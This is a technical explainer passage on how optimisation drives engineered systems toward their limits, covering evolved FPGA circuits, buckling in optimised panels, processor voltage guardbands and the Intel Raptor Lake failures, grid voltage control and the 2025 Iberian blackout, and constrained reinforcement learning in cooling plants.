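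The search began with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. It then produced the next generation from the better configurations. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly. The experiment ran for about 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks.

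The manufacturer had intended the cells as logic gates that output either 0 or 1, but the evolved circuit used them as analogue components, with voltages in between. To find which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as he could without harming the circuit, which left 32. Some of these had no connection through which they could influence the circuit's output. One cell's output led nowhere, yet fixing it severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

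The circuit worked from about 26 °C to 36 °C, the chip's temperature range during the search. It made errors at 23.5 °C, when Thompson opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening, and at 43.0 °C, when he put a light bulb next to the chip. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%. The scoring gave no credit for working in other places or at other temperatures, so the original location and temperature range acted as limits that nobody had written down.

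The circuit's dependence on its position on the chip was fairly easy to remove. Another circuit in the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson regarded the unusual use of the chip as a benefit, because the circuit performed the task with very few components, and argued that nobody could reasonably expect it to work at temperatures it had never been exposed to. Dependence on a particular chip or temperature would be a fault in a product that had to work outdoors or on thousands of chips. For such products, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, though he was not certain this would work.

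### Coincident buckling modes

Slender parts under compression can fail by buckling. They stay nearly straight until the load reaches a critical value, then bow sideways. The shape they buckle into is called a buckling mode, and most structures have several. Aircraft contain many stiffened panels, thin metal sheets with ribs attached. The sheet, or skin, can wrinkle between the ribs, or the whole panel can bow.

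Suppose a panel must carry 60 kN. Its skin would wrinkle at 60 kN, but the panel would not bow as a whole until 100 kN. An optimiser that minimises weight will remove the extra stiffness by making the ribs lighter until both kinds of buckling occur at 60 kN. In *Dangers of structural optimization* (1974), the engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt argued that this coincidence is dangerous. The two kinds of buckling interact, so small flaws can cause a sudden collapse far below the predicted load.

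*Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel* (Lillico, Butler and colleagues, 2000) describes how the interaction works. Once the skin wrinkles, the whole panel is less stiff and bows more easily. Bowing towards the ribs can compress the skin further and deepen the wrinkles. No real panel is perfectly flat, so both the wrinkling and the bowing begin before the load reaches 60 kN. If the panel had kept its heavier ribs, it could have carried more load after wrinkling.

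A single column can lose strength in the same way. *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) gives the example of a square column that can fail by buckling or by yielding, which is permanent deformation of the material. Its buckling load is Eb⁴/4L² and its yield load is σb², where b is the column's width, L its height, E the stiffness of its material and σ the material's strength. A simple optimisation chooses the thinnest column that will not buckle and the weakest material that will not yield. Both failure loads then equal the design load, which is the load the column has to carry.

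Take a column 3 metres tall and 15 centimetres wide. If it starts with a slight tilt of θ₀ radians, the load it can support once it leans at θ radians is

load ÷ design load = tanh(80(θ − θ₀)) ÷ (80 sin θ)

With no tilt, the column supports its full design load. If it starts with a tilt of 0.005 radians, which puts its top 15 millimetres out of line, it can support at most 55% of that load. It reaches this maximum when the lean has grown to 0.015 radians. Beyond that, the material is yielding so much that any further lean reduces the load the column can hold, and it collapses. A more complete calculation, in which compression also reduces the column's bending strength, gives an even lower maximum load.

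Yielding causes most of this loss. If the material could not yield, the tilted column would support more load as it leaned further, reaching 90% of the design load at a lean of 0.05 radians. Small flaws also cause disproportionately large losses. A tilt of only 0.001 radians, or 3 millimetres at the top, removes 20% of the strength. For small flaws in structures of this kind, the loss grows with roughly the two-thirds power of the flaw's size. When Kouhia and colleagues optimised for low sensitivity to flaws as well as low cost, the result was a thicker column of the weakest material available.

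Some structures are even more sensitive to flaws. Peek and Triantafyllidis note in *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members* that flaws can reduce the strength of a cylinder compressed from its ends by a factor of five or more. They also cite a lattice dome in Bucharest that failed at an estimated 40% of the load that theory predicted for a perfect dome. Neither case shows that optimisation caused the weakness. Optimisation is more closely connected to this sensitivity in optimised trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars, because designers often size the bars so that many reach their buckling loads together.

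In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues (2001) at the University of Bath compressed five aluminium panels, designed by an optimiser in three shapes, until they collapsed. Buckling modes interacted significantly in every collapse. One form of failure, in which the ribs buckled while the whole panel bowed, was "violently unstable and unpredictable". It could happen even when the first wrinkles in the skin had pushed the panel in the opposite direction. Five panels are too few to show how often optimised panels fail like this, but the tests confirm that buckling modes interact in real panels.

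### Optimising with strength in reserve

An optimiser can also produce panels that keep some strength after they first buckle. Lillico and colleagues designed a panel to carry 69 kN but allowed its skin to wrinkle at 60% of that load. They assumed that the wrinkled skin would have half its original stiffness, and that the panel would start with a bow of 1/500 of its length in either direction. The optimiser minimised the weight under these assumptions.

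Engineers built and tested four panels. The skin wrinkled at between 37 and 46 kN, but the panels failed only at 71.6, 72.0, 74.0 and 77.0 kN, all above the design load. Three of the four had their initial bow in the weaker direction. The panels could safely exceed the wrinkling limit because the engineers had made sure that the rest of the structure would still carry the load.

However, the weakest panel failed only 4% above the design load, and a more detailed computer simulation had predicted failure at 65.4 kN for a panel with the assumed bow in the weaker direction. The optimiser did not produce a satisfactory design by itself. Its constraints conflicted, and some starting points led to designs that fell well short of 69 kN, so the engineers ran it several times and used their judgement to choose among the results. After the panels failed, they could carry between 14% and 68% less load.

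In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed a more general theory of this trade-off, called highly optimised tolerance. They argued that a system tuned to withstand the disturbances its designers expect becomes fragile to unexpected disturbances and to flaws in the design. One of their models is a forest in which a planner places trees and firebreaks to maximise the expected timber left after a fire. The best layout puts many narrow firebreaks where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken stands of trees where sparks are rare. It loses little timber to the usual fires, but a spark in one of the large stands burns that whole stand.

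## Voltage and temperature limits in processors

Chip makers run processors at a higher voltage, or a slower clock, than a typical new chip needs. The extra voltage or time is called a guardband. Two kinds of search take a chip closer to its limits. A boost algorithm raises the clock speed until the chip reaches a limit on temperature, power or voltage. Undervolting lowers the voltage at the same speed, sometimes until the chip starts making errors. In some of Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors, high voltages aged one circuit so much that the guardband ran out and the chips became unstable.

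### What a guardband covers

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. In each step, signals must pass through a chain of transistors and settle before the next tick, or the chip may store a wrong value. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give the usual approximation for the delay through one logic gate:

delay ∝ V ÷ (V − Vₜ)ᵃ

Here V is the supply voltage, Vₜ is the threshold voltage at which a transistor switches on, and a is a constant, typically between 1 and 2. The delay along the slowest chain must not exceed one clock period.

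Raising the supply voltage shortens the delay, and a rise in the threshold lengthens it. With illustrative values of a 0.9 V supply, a 0.35 V threshold and a = 1.3, the gate becomes 10% slower if the threshold rises by 40 millivolts. Restoring its speed takes about 75 millivolts more supply voltage, which raises the chip's switching power by about 17%, because that power grows with the square of the voltage.

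The guardband covers several things that can slow the chip. Manufacturing leaves some chips slower than others. The supply voltage dips when many circuits switch at once, and temperature changes the circuits' delay. Transistors also age. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* that voltage on a transistor's gate traps charge in the insulating layer, and that fast-moving charge carriers damage the same layer each time the transistor switches. Both effects raise the transistor's threshold voltage. Some of the trapped charge escapes when the gate voltage is removed, but the switching damage remains.

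Protecting against voltage dips may take up the largest share of a processor's voltage margin. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020), a review of hardware margins, cites a study of a real graphics processor (GPU) in which most of the margin protected against these dips.

A fixed guardband has to cover the worst combination of all these effects, which is rare, so most chips have spare margin most of the time. Electronic Design's *Aging-Aware Dynamic Frequency Management for Modern FinFET FPGAs* describes a design that could run at 720 MHz when new and 500 MHz after five years, but is rated at 450 MHz throughout. The guardband keeps it 38% below its possible speed at first and 10% below after five years.

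Some processors adjust the guardband as they run. IBM's POWER7 has monitors that measure how much of each clock cycle is left after its slowest circuits finish. If this margin becomes too small, a fast control loop slows the clock. A slower loop raises the voltage if the average clock speed then falls below its target.

### How a boost algorithm works

The details of boost algorithms differ between manufacturers, but most repeat a cycle like this many times a second:

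1. Read the chip's temperature, its current or power, and how busy its cores are.
2. Compare each reading with its limit.
3. If there is work to speed up and every reading is below its limit, move up one step in a table that pairs each clock speed with a voltage. Raise the voltage first and then the clock, so that the circuits are always fast enough.
4. If any reading is over its limit, move down a step, lowering the clock first and then the voltage.

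The chip therefore settles at whichever limit it meets first, or at the top of the table. Nvidia's GPUs behave this way. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) notes that the advertised boost speed is a guaranteed minimum that the GPUs exceed when they have thermal and power margin. According to *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026), Nvidia's H100 can raise its clock speed while it has power headroom, and may hold or reduce it when nearing its budget of about 700 watts.

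An H100 that runs at 700 watts all day is working as intended. 700 watts is the chip's thermal design power, the heat its cooling system must be able to remove during sustained operation.

The workload determines which limit a processor reaches first. Suppose a desktop chip has limits of 250 watts and 100 °C, and its table of frequencies and voltages ends at 6 GHz and 1.5 V. With every core busy, it might reach 250 watts at 5.2 GHz and 1.25 V. With one core busy, it might use only 60 watts at 65 °C, so it can rise to 1.5 V, a higher voltage than when every core is busy.

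### Lowering the voltage instead

Undervolting uses the guardband in the table, which boost normally leaves alone while using up headroom. Omidi and colleagues tried undervolting on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, which normally ran at 1.031 V and 1,980 MHz. They kept that speed and looked for the lowest voltage at which the card could reliably finish training a neural network. That voltage was 0.806 V for two networks and 0.837 V for a third, or 19% to 22% below normal. They report power savings of 34% to 39%, about what one would expect if power depended only on the square of the voltage.

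When Omidi and colleagues repeated a multiplication a billion times on the card at these voltages, some bits in the results flipped. Nearly all of them were bits that barely affect a number's value. A trained network was about as accurate at the low voltage as at the normal one, but the same errors could matter in a program that needs exact answers.

*VeSGA* (2026) tested an AI accelerator built on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a reconfigurable chip like the one Thompson used for his evolved circuit. At a clock speed of 187.5 MHz, lowering the voltage from 0.85 V to 0.65 V halved the switching energy, and every result stayed identical to the last bit. The board's regulator could go no lower, so the guardband at that speed was at least 0.2 V. The first errors came when the clock speed was raised to 214 MHz, and they occurred in the block that the design software had identified as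 the slowest.

These measurements come from single devices over short periods. Part of the 0.2 V margin measured on each device allows for slower chips, hotter rooms and ageing. An owner who undervolts a new card to the edge of stability removes the allowance for ageing, and will probably have to raise the voltage again as the card wears. That can be reasonable for someone who checks the results and can turn the voltage back up.

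### Razor

In 2003, engineers at the University of Michigan and the chip designer ARM introduced Razor, a design that lets a processor find its own lowest voltage. It stores the result of each critical step twice, once at the normal clock tick and again slightly later in a backup circuit. If the two values differ, the signal arrived late, so the processor replaces the first value with the second and repeats any work that depended on the first. A controller lowers the voltage when the error rate is below a target and raises it when the rate is above the target.

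This works because few calculations use the slowest chain of transistors. In tests of a multiplier circuit, the first errors appeared at 1.54 V. At 1.52 V, the circuit made about one error in 1.8 billion multiplications. At 1.36 V, it got 1.3% of them wrong. Not counting the energy needed to correct errors, it used 35% less energy at that voltage than at the 1.69 V a conventional guardband would have required.

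Razor also changes which voltage is most efficient. An ordinary processor must avoid all timing errors, so its most efficient voltage is the lowest one that causes none. Razor can correct errors, but each correction uses about 18 times the energy of the addition that failed. Below some voltage, corrections use more energy than the lower voltage saves, so the most efficient setting has a small error rate. In simulations of an adder circuit running 11 programs, that rate was between 0.01% and 2.67%, and the average energy saving was 42%.

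Razor still has a hard lower limit on voltage, because the backup value must always be correct. The prototype could guarantee this only down to 1.2 V. The most efficient voltage for four of the 11 programs was below this limit, so the prototype would have to run them at 1.2 V.

Bull, Dasika and colleagues built a later version into a working ARM processor, described in *A Power efficient 32bit ARM Processor using Timing error Detection*. AI accelerators can sometimes leave the errors uncorrected, but only in their arithmetic. *VeSGA* found that errors did gradual harm in the circuits that carry data but more severe harm in the control circuits. *GAVINA* (2025) describes an accelerator that undervolts only its array of arithmetic units and keeps its control logic and memory at voltages that avoid timing errors.

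### The Intel failures

According to Notebookcheck, Korean players of the video game Tekken 8 were the first to report the Intel fault widely. Programs crashed and computers repeatedly froze. Intel found that the minimum voltage needed by several cores in affected processors had risen significantly. Suppose a new core needs 1.20 V at some speed and the table specifies 1.30 V. If ageing raises the minimum to 1.32 V, the core will make errors at a setting that used to be safe.

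Intel took more than half a year to find the root cause of the instability, heise online's *Defective Raptor Lake CPUs* reported. Intel employee Thomas Hannaford announced it on the company's forum. His *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* identified the weak point as a clock tree circuit inside the cores. A clock tree carries the clock signal to the rest of a core, and this circuit was especially vulnerable to ageing at high voltage and temperature. As it aged, it could change the signal's duty cycle, the share of each tick for which the signal is high. Circuits that depend on the shortened part of the tick then have less time to finish.

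Intel identified four operating scenarios that could cause this ageing, and issued a remedy for each:

| What happened | Remedy | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Motherboards supplied power beyond Intel's guidance | Intel's default settings | May 2024 |
| A boost feature let i9 processors keep running in faster states at high temperatures | Microcode 0x125 | June 2024 |
| Microcode requested high voltages often enough, and for long enough, to cause damage | Microcode 0x129 | August 2024 |
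| Microcode and motherboard firmware requested high voltages, especially when the processor was idle or lightly loaded | Microcode 0x12B | September 2024 |

Microcode is low-level software that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. Update 0x129 limited voltage requests above 1.55 V, and 0x12B included both earlier microcode fixes. Intel released a further update, 0x12F, after reports about computers that had run for several days under light workloads. Intel said the new update did not change its diagnosis. Reports of instability were at an all-time low at the time but had not stopped, according to Tom's Hardware's *Raptor Lake instability saga continues as Intel releases 0x12F update*.

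The updates could slow further ageing but not repair a worn circuit. Intel described the 1.55 V limit as a preventive measure for processors that were still stable. It extended the warranty and told owners of unstable processors to contact their supplier or customer support.

Intel also confirmed a separate manufacturing fault, oxidation in the vertical connections between a chip's layers. It said it had corrected the fault in early 2023 and could link only a small number of the instability reports to it.

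### Bugs and deliberate use of headroom

Only the motherboard settings were a deliberate use of headroom. A higher power limit lets the boost algorithm run the processor faster for longer. The algorithm will use all the power it is allowed, much as the processor in the earlier example got hotter when its limit was raised. Whoever chose the settings gained speed but also made the processor wear out faster, whether or not they knew it.

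The boost feature on the i9 processors was meant to depend on temperature, but its algorithm did not apply that condition properly. Intel said that a microcode algorithm had also made incorrect voltage requests, and its tests suggest that the extra voltage did not increase speed. On an i9-14900K, the difference in speed between microcode versions 0x125 and 0x12B was no larger than the normal variation between runs. Even optimising for speed alone would therefore have given no reason to request that voltage. Hannaford does not say how much of the damage came from each scenario, so the failures cannot be attributed to aggressive boosting alone.

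The damage seems to have required high voltages and clock speeds. Intel said its 12th generation desktop processors were not at risk because they used lower voltages and boost speeds. It also said its 13th and 14th generation mobile processors were unaffected, although some use the same silicon as their desktop counterparts. HotHardware's *Intel Says Arrow Lake And 14th/13th Gen Mobile CPUs Are Immune* infers that the mobile versions must pair voltages and speeds differently.

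### Why momentary limits missed the wear

A boost algorithm compares the present temperature, power and voltage with their limits, but wear depends on the processor's whole history. Intel wrote that periods of high voltage can accumulate and contribute to the rise in the minimum voltage a processor needs to run. Under a limit of 1.55 V, one processor could spend a minute a day at 1.55 V and another could spend all 24 hours there. Both would stay within the limit, although the second would spend 1,440 times as long at that voltage.

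Power and temperature limits are least useful when a chip is nearly idle, because both power and temperature are low then. After Intel had capped the voltage, its last two updates dealt with idle and lightly loaded processors.

Always keeping voltage and temperature at levels a chip can sustain for its whole life would make it slower for every owner, including those who need top speed for only a few minutes a day. The alternative is to track wear and count it against a lifetime allowance.

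### Counting ageing as a cost

*HiDVFS* (2026) presents a learned scheduler for multicore processors whose objective rewards finishing work quickly and penalises energy use and high temperatures. Lower temperatures tend to slow ageing, but the objective does not account for wear that has already occurred.

Xie and colleagues studied controllers that start a new chip at a low supply voltage and raise it only when ageing makes the circuits too slow. This avoids running the chip for years at a higher voltage than it needs, but each increase also speeds up ageing, which brings the next increase sooner. In their simulation of an AI accelerator, the supply voltage rose from 0.90 V to 1.02 V over ten years in steps of 10 millivolts. The threshold voltage of one type of transistor rose by 105 millivolts, compared with 73 millivolts if the supply had stayed at 0.90 V.

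Xie and colleagues proposed delaying each voltage increase until timing errors would reduce a neural network's accuracy by more than 0.5%. They tested this policy separately on nine components of LLaMA-3-8B, a language model. Six could run for ten years without any increase. One was so sensitive to errors that its voltage still reached 1.01 V, and the policy cut its power use by only 3.1%. The average saving was 14%. They note that a single flipped bit can be catastrophic in general-purpose computing, so the policy suits only work that tolerates errors.

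ARES, a controller for FPGAs, is trained in a simulator through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Saher Elsayed, a chip engineer at Altera, describes it in the Electronic Design article. Every 10 milliseconds, ARES reads the chip's temperature, voltage and workload, the speed of small test circuits that slow down with age, and a running total of estimated wear. It then chooses one of six pairs of clock speed and voltage. Its reward increases with the work done and decreases with energy use, timing violations and the estimated rise in threshold voltage. The designers set the ageing penalty so that the total rise stays within 40 millivolts over the chip's rated life, with a 10% safety margin. Without the penalty, Elsayed writes, a naive agent would run the chip at maximum speed and voltage all the time.

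In the simulations, a chip controlled by ARES did 46% more work than one with a fixed guardband and used 34% less energy per operation, so its total power was about 4% lower. ARES ran the chip well above its rated speed at first and slowed it as it aged. Across 96 simulated chips, ARES recovered an average of 28% in clock speed, and never less than 15%. The designers have run the control loop on real hardware to check its timing, but have not yet measured how a real chip ages under it.

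The newness of a chip may explain less of this gain than the article suggests. Electronic Design says that most of the recoverable speed is available in the first three years, but also that a transistor's threshold voltage rises with time raised to a power between 0.14 and 0.35, depending on the type of ageing. Under constant stress, a transistor would then reach between 66% and 84% of its ten-year rise within three years. Much of the recovered speed may instead come from chips that are better or cooler than the worst case.

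A wear budget also protects only the parts whose ageing it tracks. Intel's fault was in one unusually vulnerable circuit, and test circuits elsewhere on the chip might not have detected it. ARES has some protection against such faults, because its hardware returns the chip to its fixed guardband if timing violations keep recurring or the test circuits age differently from the model's predictions. The hardware also does this if the controller sends no signal for 100 milliseconds, so the protection still works if the controller fails. Elsayed still expects cautious users to keep the fixed guardband, because nobody has settled how to certify a learned controller for uses such as aircraft and medical devices.

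## Voltage limits in power grids

Electricity companies must keep the voltage they supply to each customer between a lower and an upper limit. An optimiser's objective and the equipment customers are using determine which limit it reaches. A program that minimises energy use usually lowers the voltage until the point in the network with the lowest voltage is at the lower limit. One that minimises losses in the lines may raise the voltage to the upper limit.

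Generators connected to the high-voltage lines that carry power across a country disconnect if the voltage rises too far. In Spain, they were allowed to disconnect at voltages at or just above the grid's operating limit. On 28 April 2025, a rapid rise in voltage set off a cascade of disconnections that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

### How lower voltage saves energy

A simple electric heater has a fixed resistance, so its power grows with the square of the voltage. One rated at 1,000 watts at 120 volts gives 1,103 watts at 126 volts and 903 watts at 114 volts. A laptop charger draws about the same power at any voltage in its range, because it takes more current as the voltage falls. Engineers represent a mixture of equipment with the ZIP model:

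power = nominal power × (Z·v² + I·v + P)

Here v is the voltage divided by its nominal value. Z, I and P are the shares of the load that behave like a constant resistance (or impedance), a constant current and a constant power, and they add up to 1. Fatima, Butt and Li (2026) use 0.24, 0.36 and 0.40 as a representative mix in *Coordinated Conservation Voltage Reduction and Network Topology Reconfiguration in Active Distribution Networks*. With these shares, lowering the voltage from 126 to 114 volts cuts demand by 8%.

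Conservation voltage reduction means supplying customers at a voltage near the bottom of the permitted range to reduce the power they draw. The American standard ANSI C84.1 normally requires between 114 and 126 volts at the customer's connection on a 120-volt supply, or 95% to 105% of nominal. The saving in energy can be smaller than the saving in power, because a heater with a thermostat runs for longer at a lower voltage.

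The company controls the voltage mainly at the substation, where a line called a feeder starts carrying power to the customers. Voltage falls along the feeder because the line has resistance, so the lowest voltage is usually at the far end. Suppose the substation supplies 124 volts (on the customers' 120-volt scale) and the farthest customer receives 118. Each one-volt reduction at the substation lowers the voltage by about a volt everywhere and saves a little more energy. An optimiser therefore keeps reducing the voltage until the farthest customer receives 114 volts, the lower limit, with the substation at 120. Every other customer still receives more than 114 volts, but the optimiser can't reduce their voltage further without taking the farthest customer below the limit.

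To save more, the company has to raise the voltage at the weakest point. Solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, can do this by adjusting their reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid in each cycle without doing useful work. Supplying it raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. *Distributed Optimal Conservation Voltage Reduction in Integrated Primary-Secondary Distribution Systems* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) simulated this on a real feeder in the American Midwest with 44 local networks. In the simulation, an inverter at the end of one long local line had to supply reactive power all day to keep the voltage above the limit.

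The control reduced energy use over the day by 13.2% to 13.6%, more than lower demand alone can explain. In Zhang and colleagues' load model, even moving every customer from the top of the voltage range to the bottom would cut demand by only about 7%. The larger reduction may arise because the optimiser minimises the power drawn through the substation, which includes line losses and excludes demand that the solar panels meet.

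When the optimiser's model left out the local networks, the voltage in one of them fell to 93.77% of nominal, or 112.5 volts. The settings met every limit in the model, but the model did not include the point where the voltage was lowest. Supplying a customer at 114 volts is correct and intended, provided that the company knows the voltage at the customer's own connection.

### Why minimising losses can raise the voltage

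The power lost in a line is its resistance multiplied by the square of the current. In a simple example, a line with a resistance of 0.1 ohms connects two buses, the points where lines, generators and loads meet. One bus is a substation and the other is a customer, and the voltage at each must stay between 114 and 126 volts.

At the lower limit, the substation supplies 119 volts and the customer receives 114. Suppose the customer draws 50 amperes at that voltage. The line then loses 250 watts, and the substation supplies 5,950 watts in total. If the substation goes up to 126 volts, the result depends on the type of load:

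| Load | Line loss at 126 V | Total power at 126 V |
|---|---|---|
| Constant power | 221 W | 5,921 W |
| Representative mix | 245 W | 6,235 W |
| Constant current | 250 W | 6,300 W |
| Fixed resistance | 280 W | 6,671 W |

A constant-power load draws less current at a higher voltage, so an optimiser that minimises losses raises the voltage until it reaches 126 volts at the substation. A fixed-resistance load draws more current at a higher voltage, so the same optimiser lowers the voltage until it falls to 114 volts at the customer.

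With the representative mix, minimising losses puts the substation at the upper limit of 126 volts and saves 5 watts, while minimising total power puts the customer at the lower limit of 114 volts and saves 285 watts.

### Savings in simulated networks

Fatima and colleagues minimised line losses over 24 hours in a standard 33-bus test network, modified to have two substations. Every bus had to stay between 95% and 105% of nominal voltage. In the comparison case, they fixed both substations at 105%. With constant-power loads, letting the optimiser choose the substation voltages did not lower losses further, because those voltages were already at the upper limit.

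With the representative mix of loads, the optimiser again hardly changed the voltage, and demand fell by 0.01%. When the fixed-resistance share rose from 24% to 40%, exceeding the constant-power share, the optimiser lowered the voltage and demand fell by 8.05%. With only fixed-resistance loads, demand fell by 14.36%.

The optimiser could also open and close switches to change which lines and which substation fed each customer. With the representative mix, rearranging the network cut losses by 2.50%, and allowing the voltage to vary as well raised the saving to 2.91%. The extra saving averaged about 70 watts in a network whose customers were using 2.1 megawatts. The optimiser achieved it by lowering the network's minimum voltage from 100.8% of nominal to exactly 95%. Customers' demand also fell by 2.46%, a much larger benefit that was not part of the objective.

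The combined method's effect on demand also depended on local generation. The method barely reduced demand when there was none. It reduced demand by 2.45% at the reference level of solar panels, batteries and generators, 2.07% at twice that level and 0.16% at four times. This is probably because the lines carry only the difference between demand and local generation. When local generation meets part of the demand, a small cut in demand removes a larger share of what the lines carry, which favours a lower voltage. Once generation exceeds demand, the lines carry the surplus away, and a higher voltage reduces the current.

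In a larger network with 123 buses, rearranging the lines cut losses by 19.3%. Controlling the voltage hardly changed the losses, but it reduced demand by 2.3% to 2.4% and took the lowest voltage to 95%. The combined method could also serve 120% of normal demand, which the fixed network could not, but this loaded one of the three substations to 99.4% of its capacity.

### What a relaxed lower limit costs

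In an earlier study, *Optimal Loss Reduction in Distribution Networks Using Conservation Voltage Reduction and Network Topology Reconfiguration*, Fatima, Butt and Li (2026) let the voltage go slightly below the usual minimum. On a version of the 123-bus network, voltage control alone cut losses by 12.9%, from about 17 to 14.8 kilowatts. Voltage control and rearranged lines together cut them by 20.6%, to 13.5 kilowatts. The combined saving of 3.5 kilowatts is about 0.1% of the power supplied to the network's 3.14-megawatt load.

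Fatima and colleagues do not say how far they relaxed the limit or compare the result with one at the original limit, so the relaxation's contribution is unknown. It may have been larger than they suggest. They describe voltage reductions of 3% to 5%, but in the 33-bus network demand from fixed-resistance loads fell by 13.7%, which requires a voltage about 7% lower.

The Lagrange multiplier on the lower limit measures how much the objective improves per volt that the limit is relaxed, but it omits any effects on customers that the objective leaves out. Suppose the minimum falls from 114 to 111 volts. For a customer at the far end of the feeder, a heater's output and a motor's starting torque both fall by about 5%. A heavily loaded motor may then fail to start, and a motor that is already running may draw more current and get hotter.

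The customer also has less protection against sudden dips. If a large motor starting nearby lowers the voltage by 4 volts, the customer receives 107 volts instead of 110. ANSI C84.1 allows 110 volts for limited periods, but not 107. A company that relaxes the limit therefore needs evidence that its customers' equipment will still work, as well as a calculation of the energy saved.

### Spain's narrow gap

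At the upper voltage limit, equipment can disconnect to prevent damage. Spain's main transmission grid has a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Its upper limit was 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the European association of grid operators on the official investigation. The harmonised European range is 380 to 420 kV.

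Sources differ on how long the Spanish grid was allowed to stay at 435 kV. ENTSO-E describes such voltages as occasionally permitted. In its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), EPRI, an American research institute, understands the Spanish regulator to have allowed them continuously. Two Spanish electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains in its account of the final report that generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. This left a gap of zero or 5 kV between the operating limit and the lowest permitted trip threshold, whereas a 420 kV limit would have left 15 or 20 kV. The investigators also found that some generators had trip thresholds below the required values, and that some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak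 to pass.

The rules were flawed because they let generators disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach. A limit of 435 kV would not have been a problem in itself if the grid's equipment could withstand it and every generator stayed connected at voltages well above it.

### The cascade of 28 April 2025

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, while the voltage was low during the oscillations.

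By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kV, at least 15 kV under the Spanish limit. Then large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. As their output fell they absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of overvoltage, removing 355 megawatts of generation. The voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the earlier factual report. EPRI thinks the transformer most likely disconnected because the voltage was rising too fast. Transformers like this one adjust their voltage ratio in slow mechanical steps, so a rapid rise on the 400 kV side can cause an overvoltage on the lower-voltage side,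 where the plants connect.

The disconnected plants stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. At 12:33:16, plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing another 727 megawatts. The last voltage readings there were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, above the European limit but within the Spanish one. Over the next two seconds, a further 928 megawatts of generation disconnected across five provinces.

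The Spanish and Portuguese grids began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19, and within five seconds their last link to France had disconnected. Automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, and the standard response is to disconnect customers. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage, so EPRI suggests it may have made the overvoltage worse.

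### Other causes

The investigators found no single root cause and did not assign liability. Several large conventional generators provided less reactive power control than the rules required, and faced no financial penalty for it. Operators had to switch shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could neither see nor control, also disconnected as the voltage rose.

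The final report does not identify an optimiser as a cause. Nobody was holding the grid at 435 kV to save energy or money, and the grid still had headroom a minute before the first large disconnection. Financial incentives did make the voltage harder to control, however. EPRI notes that some renewable plants cut their output quickly when the electricity price turned negative that morning and raised it again when the price recovered. Each change in output also changed the reactive power the plants absorbed. Their owners were responding sensibly to prices that did not include the effect on voltage.

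The first disconnection happened below even the European limit, so the narrow gap cannot explain it. The gap mattered more once the voltage was rising. Between 420 and 435 kV, the grid was still within its permitted range, but generators could disconnect with little or no further rise, and each disconnection pushed the voltage closer to the remaining generators' thresholds.

### The recommended voltage range

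The investigators recommended that Spain strictly apply the European range of 380 to 420 kV. Spain's energy regulator, CNMC (2026), has also called for progress on harmonising voltage limits.

A lower limit would leave more time to act, but not much. EPRI found that the voltage sometimes rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. At that rate, it would cross a 5 kV gap in 10 seconds and a 20 kV gap in 40. Operators who must choose a reactor and connect it by hand could easily need longer.

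The investigators therefore also recommended that reactors switch automatically and that generators respond to the voltage itself. Their simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Spain has since changed its rules to let renewable plants help control the voltage. The change took full effect on 17 March 2026, according to a statement by trade associations quoted in PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

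## Learning controllers in cooling plants and other industrial systems

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent reads the state of a system, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward. An agent in a cooling plant might read the sensors, choose water temperatures and pump speeds, and lose reward for every kilowatt-hour the plant uses. With that reward alone, it would learn to switch the plant off, so its designers must also give it limits.

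Engineers can penalise the agent for breaking a limit during training, or they can remove actions that would probably break a limit from the agent's options before it chooses. With either method, if moving towards a limit saves energy, the agent will usually end up close to it.

### A price for breaking limits

Constrained reinforcement learning gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be the minutes a room spends above a temperature limit, or the tonnes of carbon dioxide a factory emits. The agent's task is to

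maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

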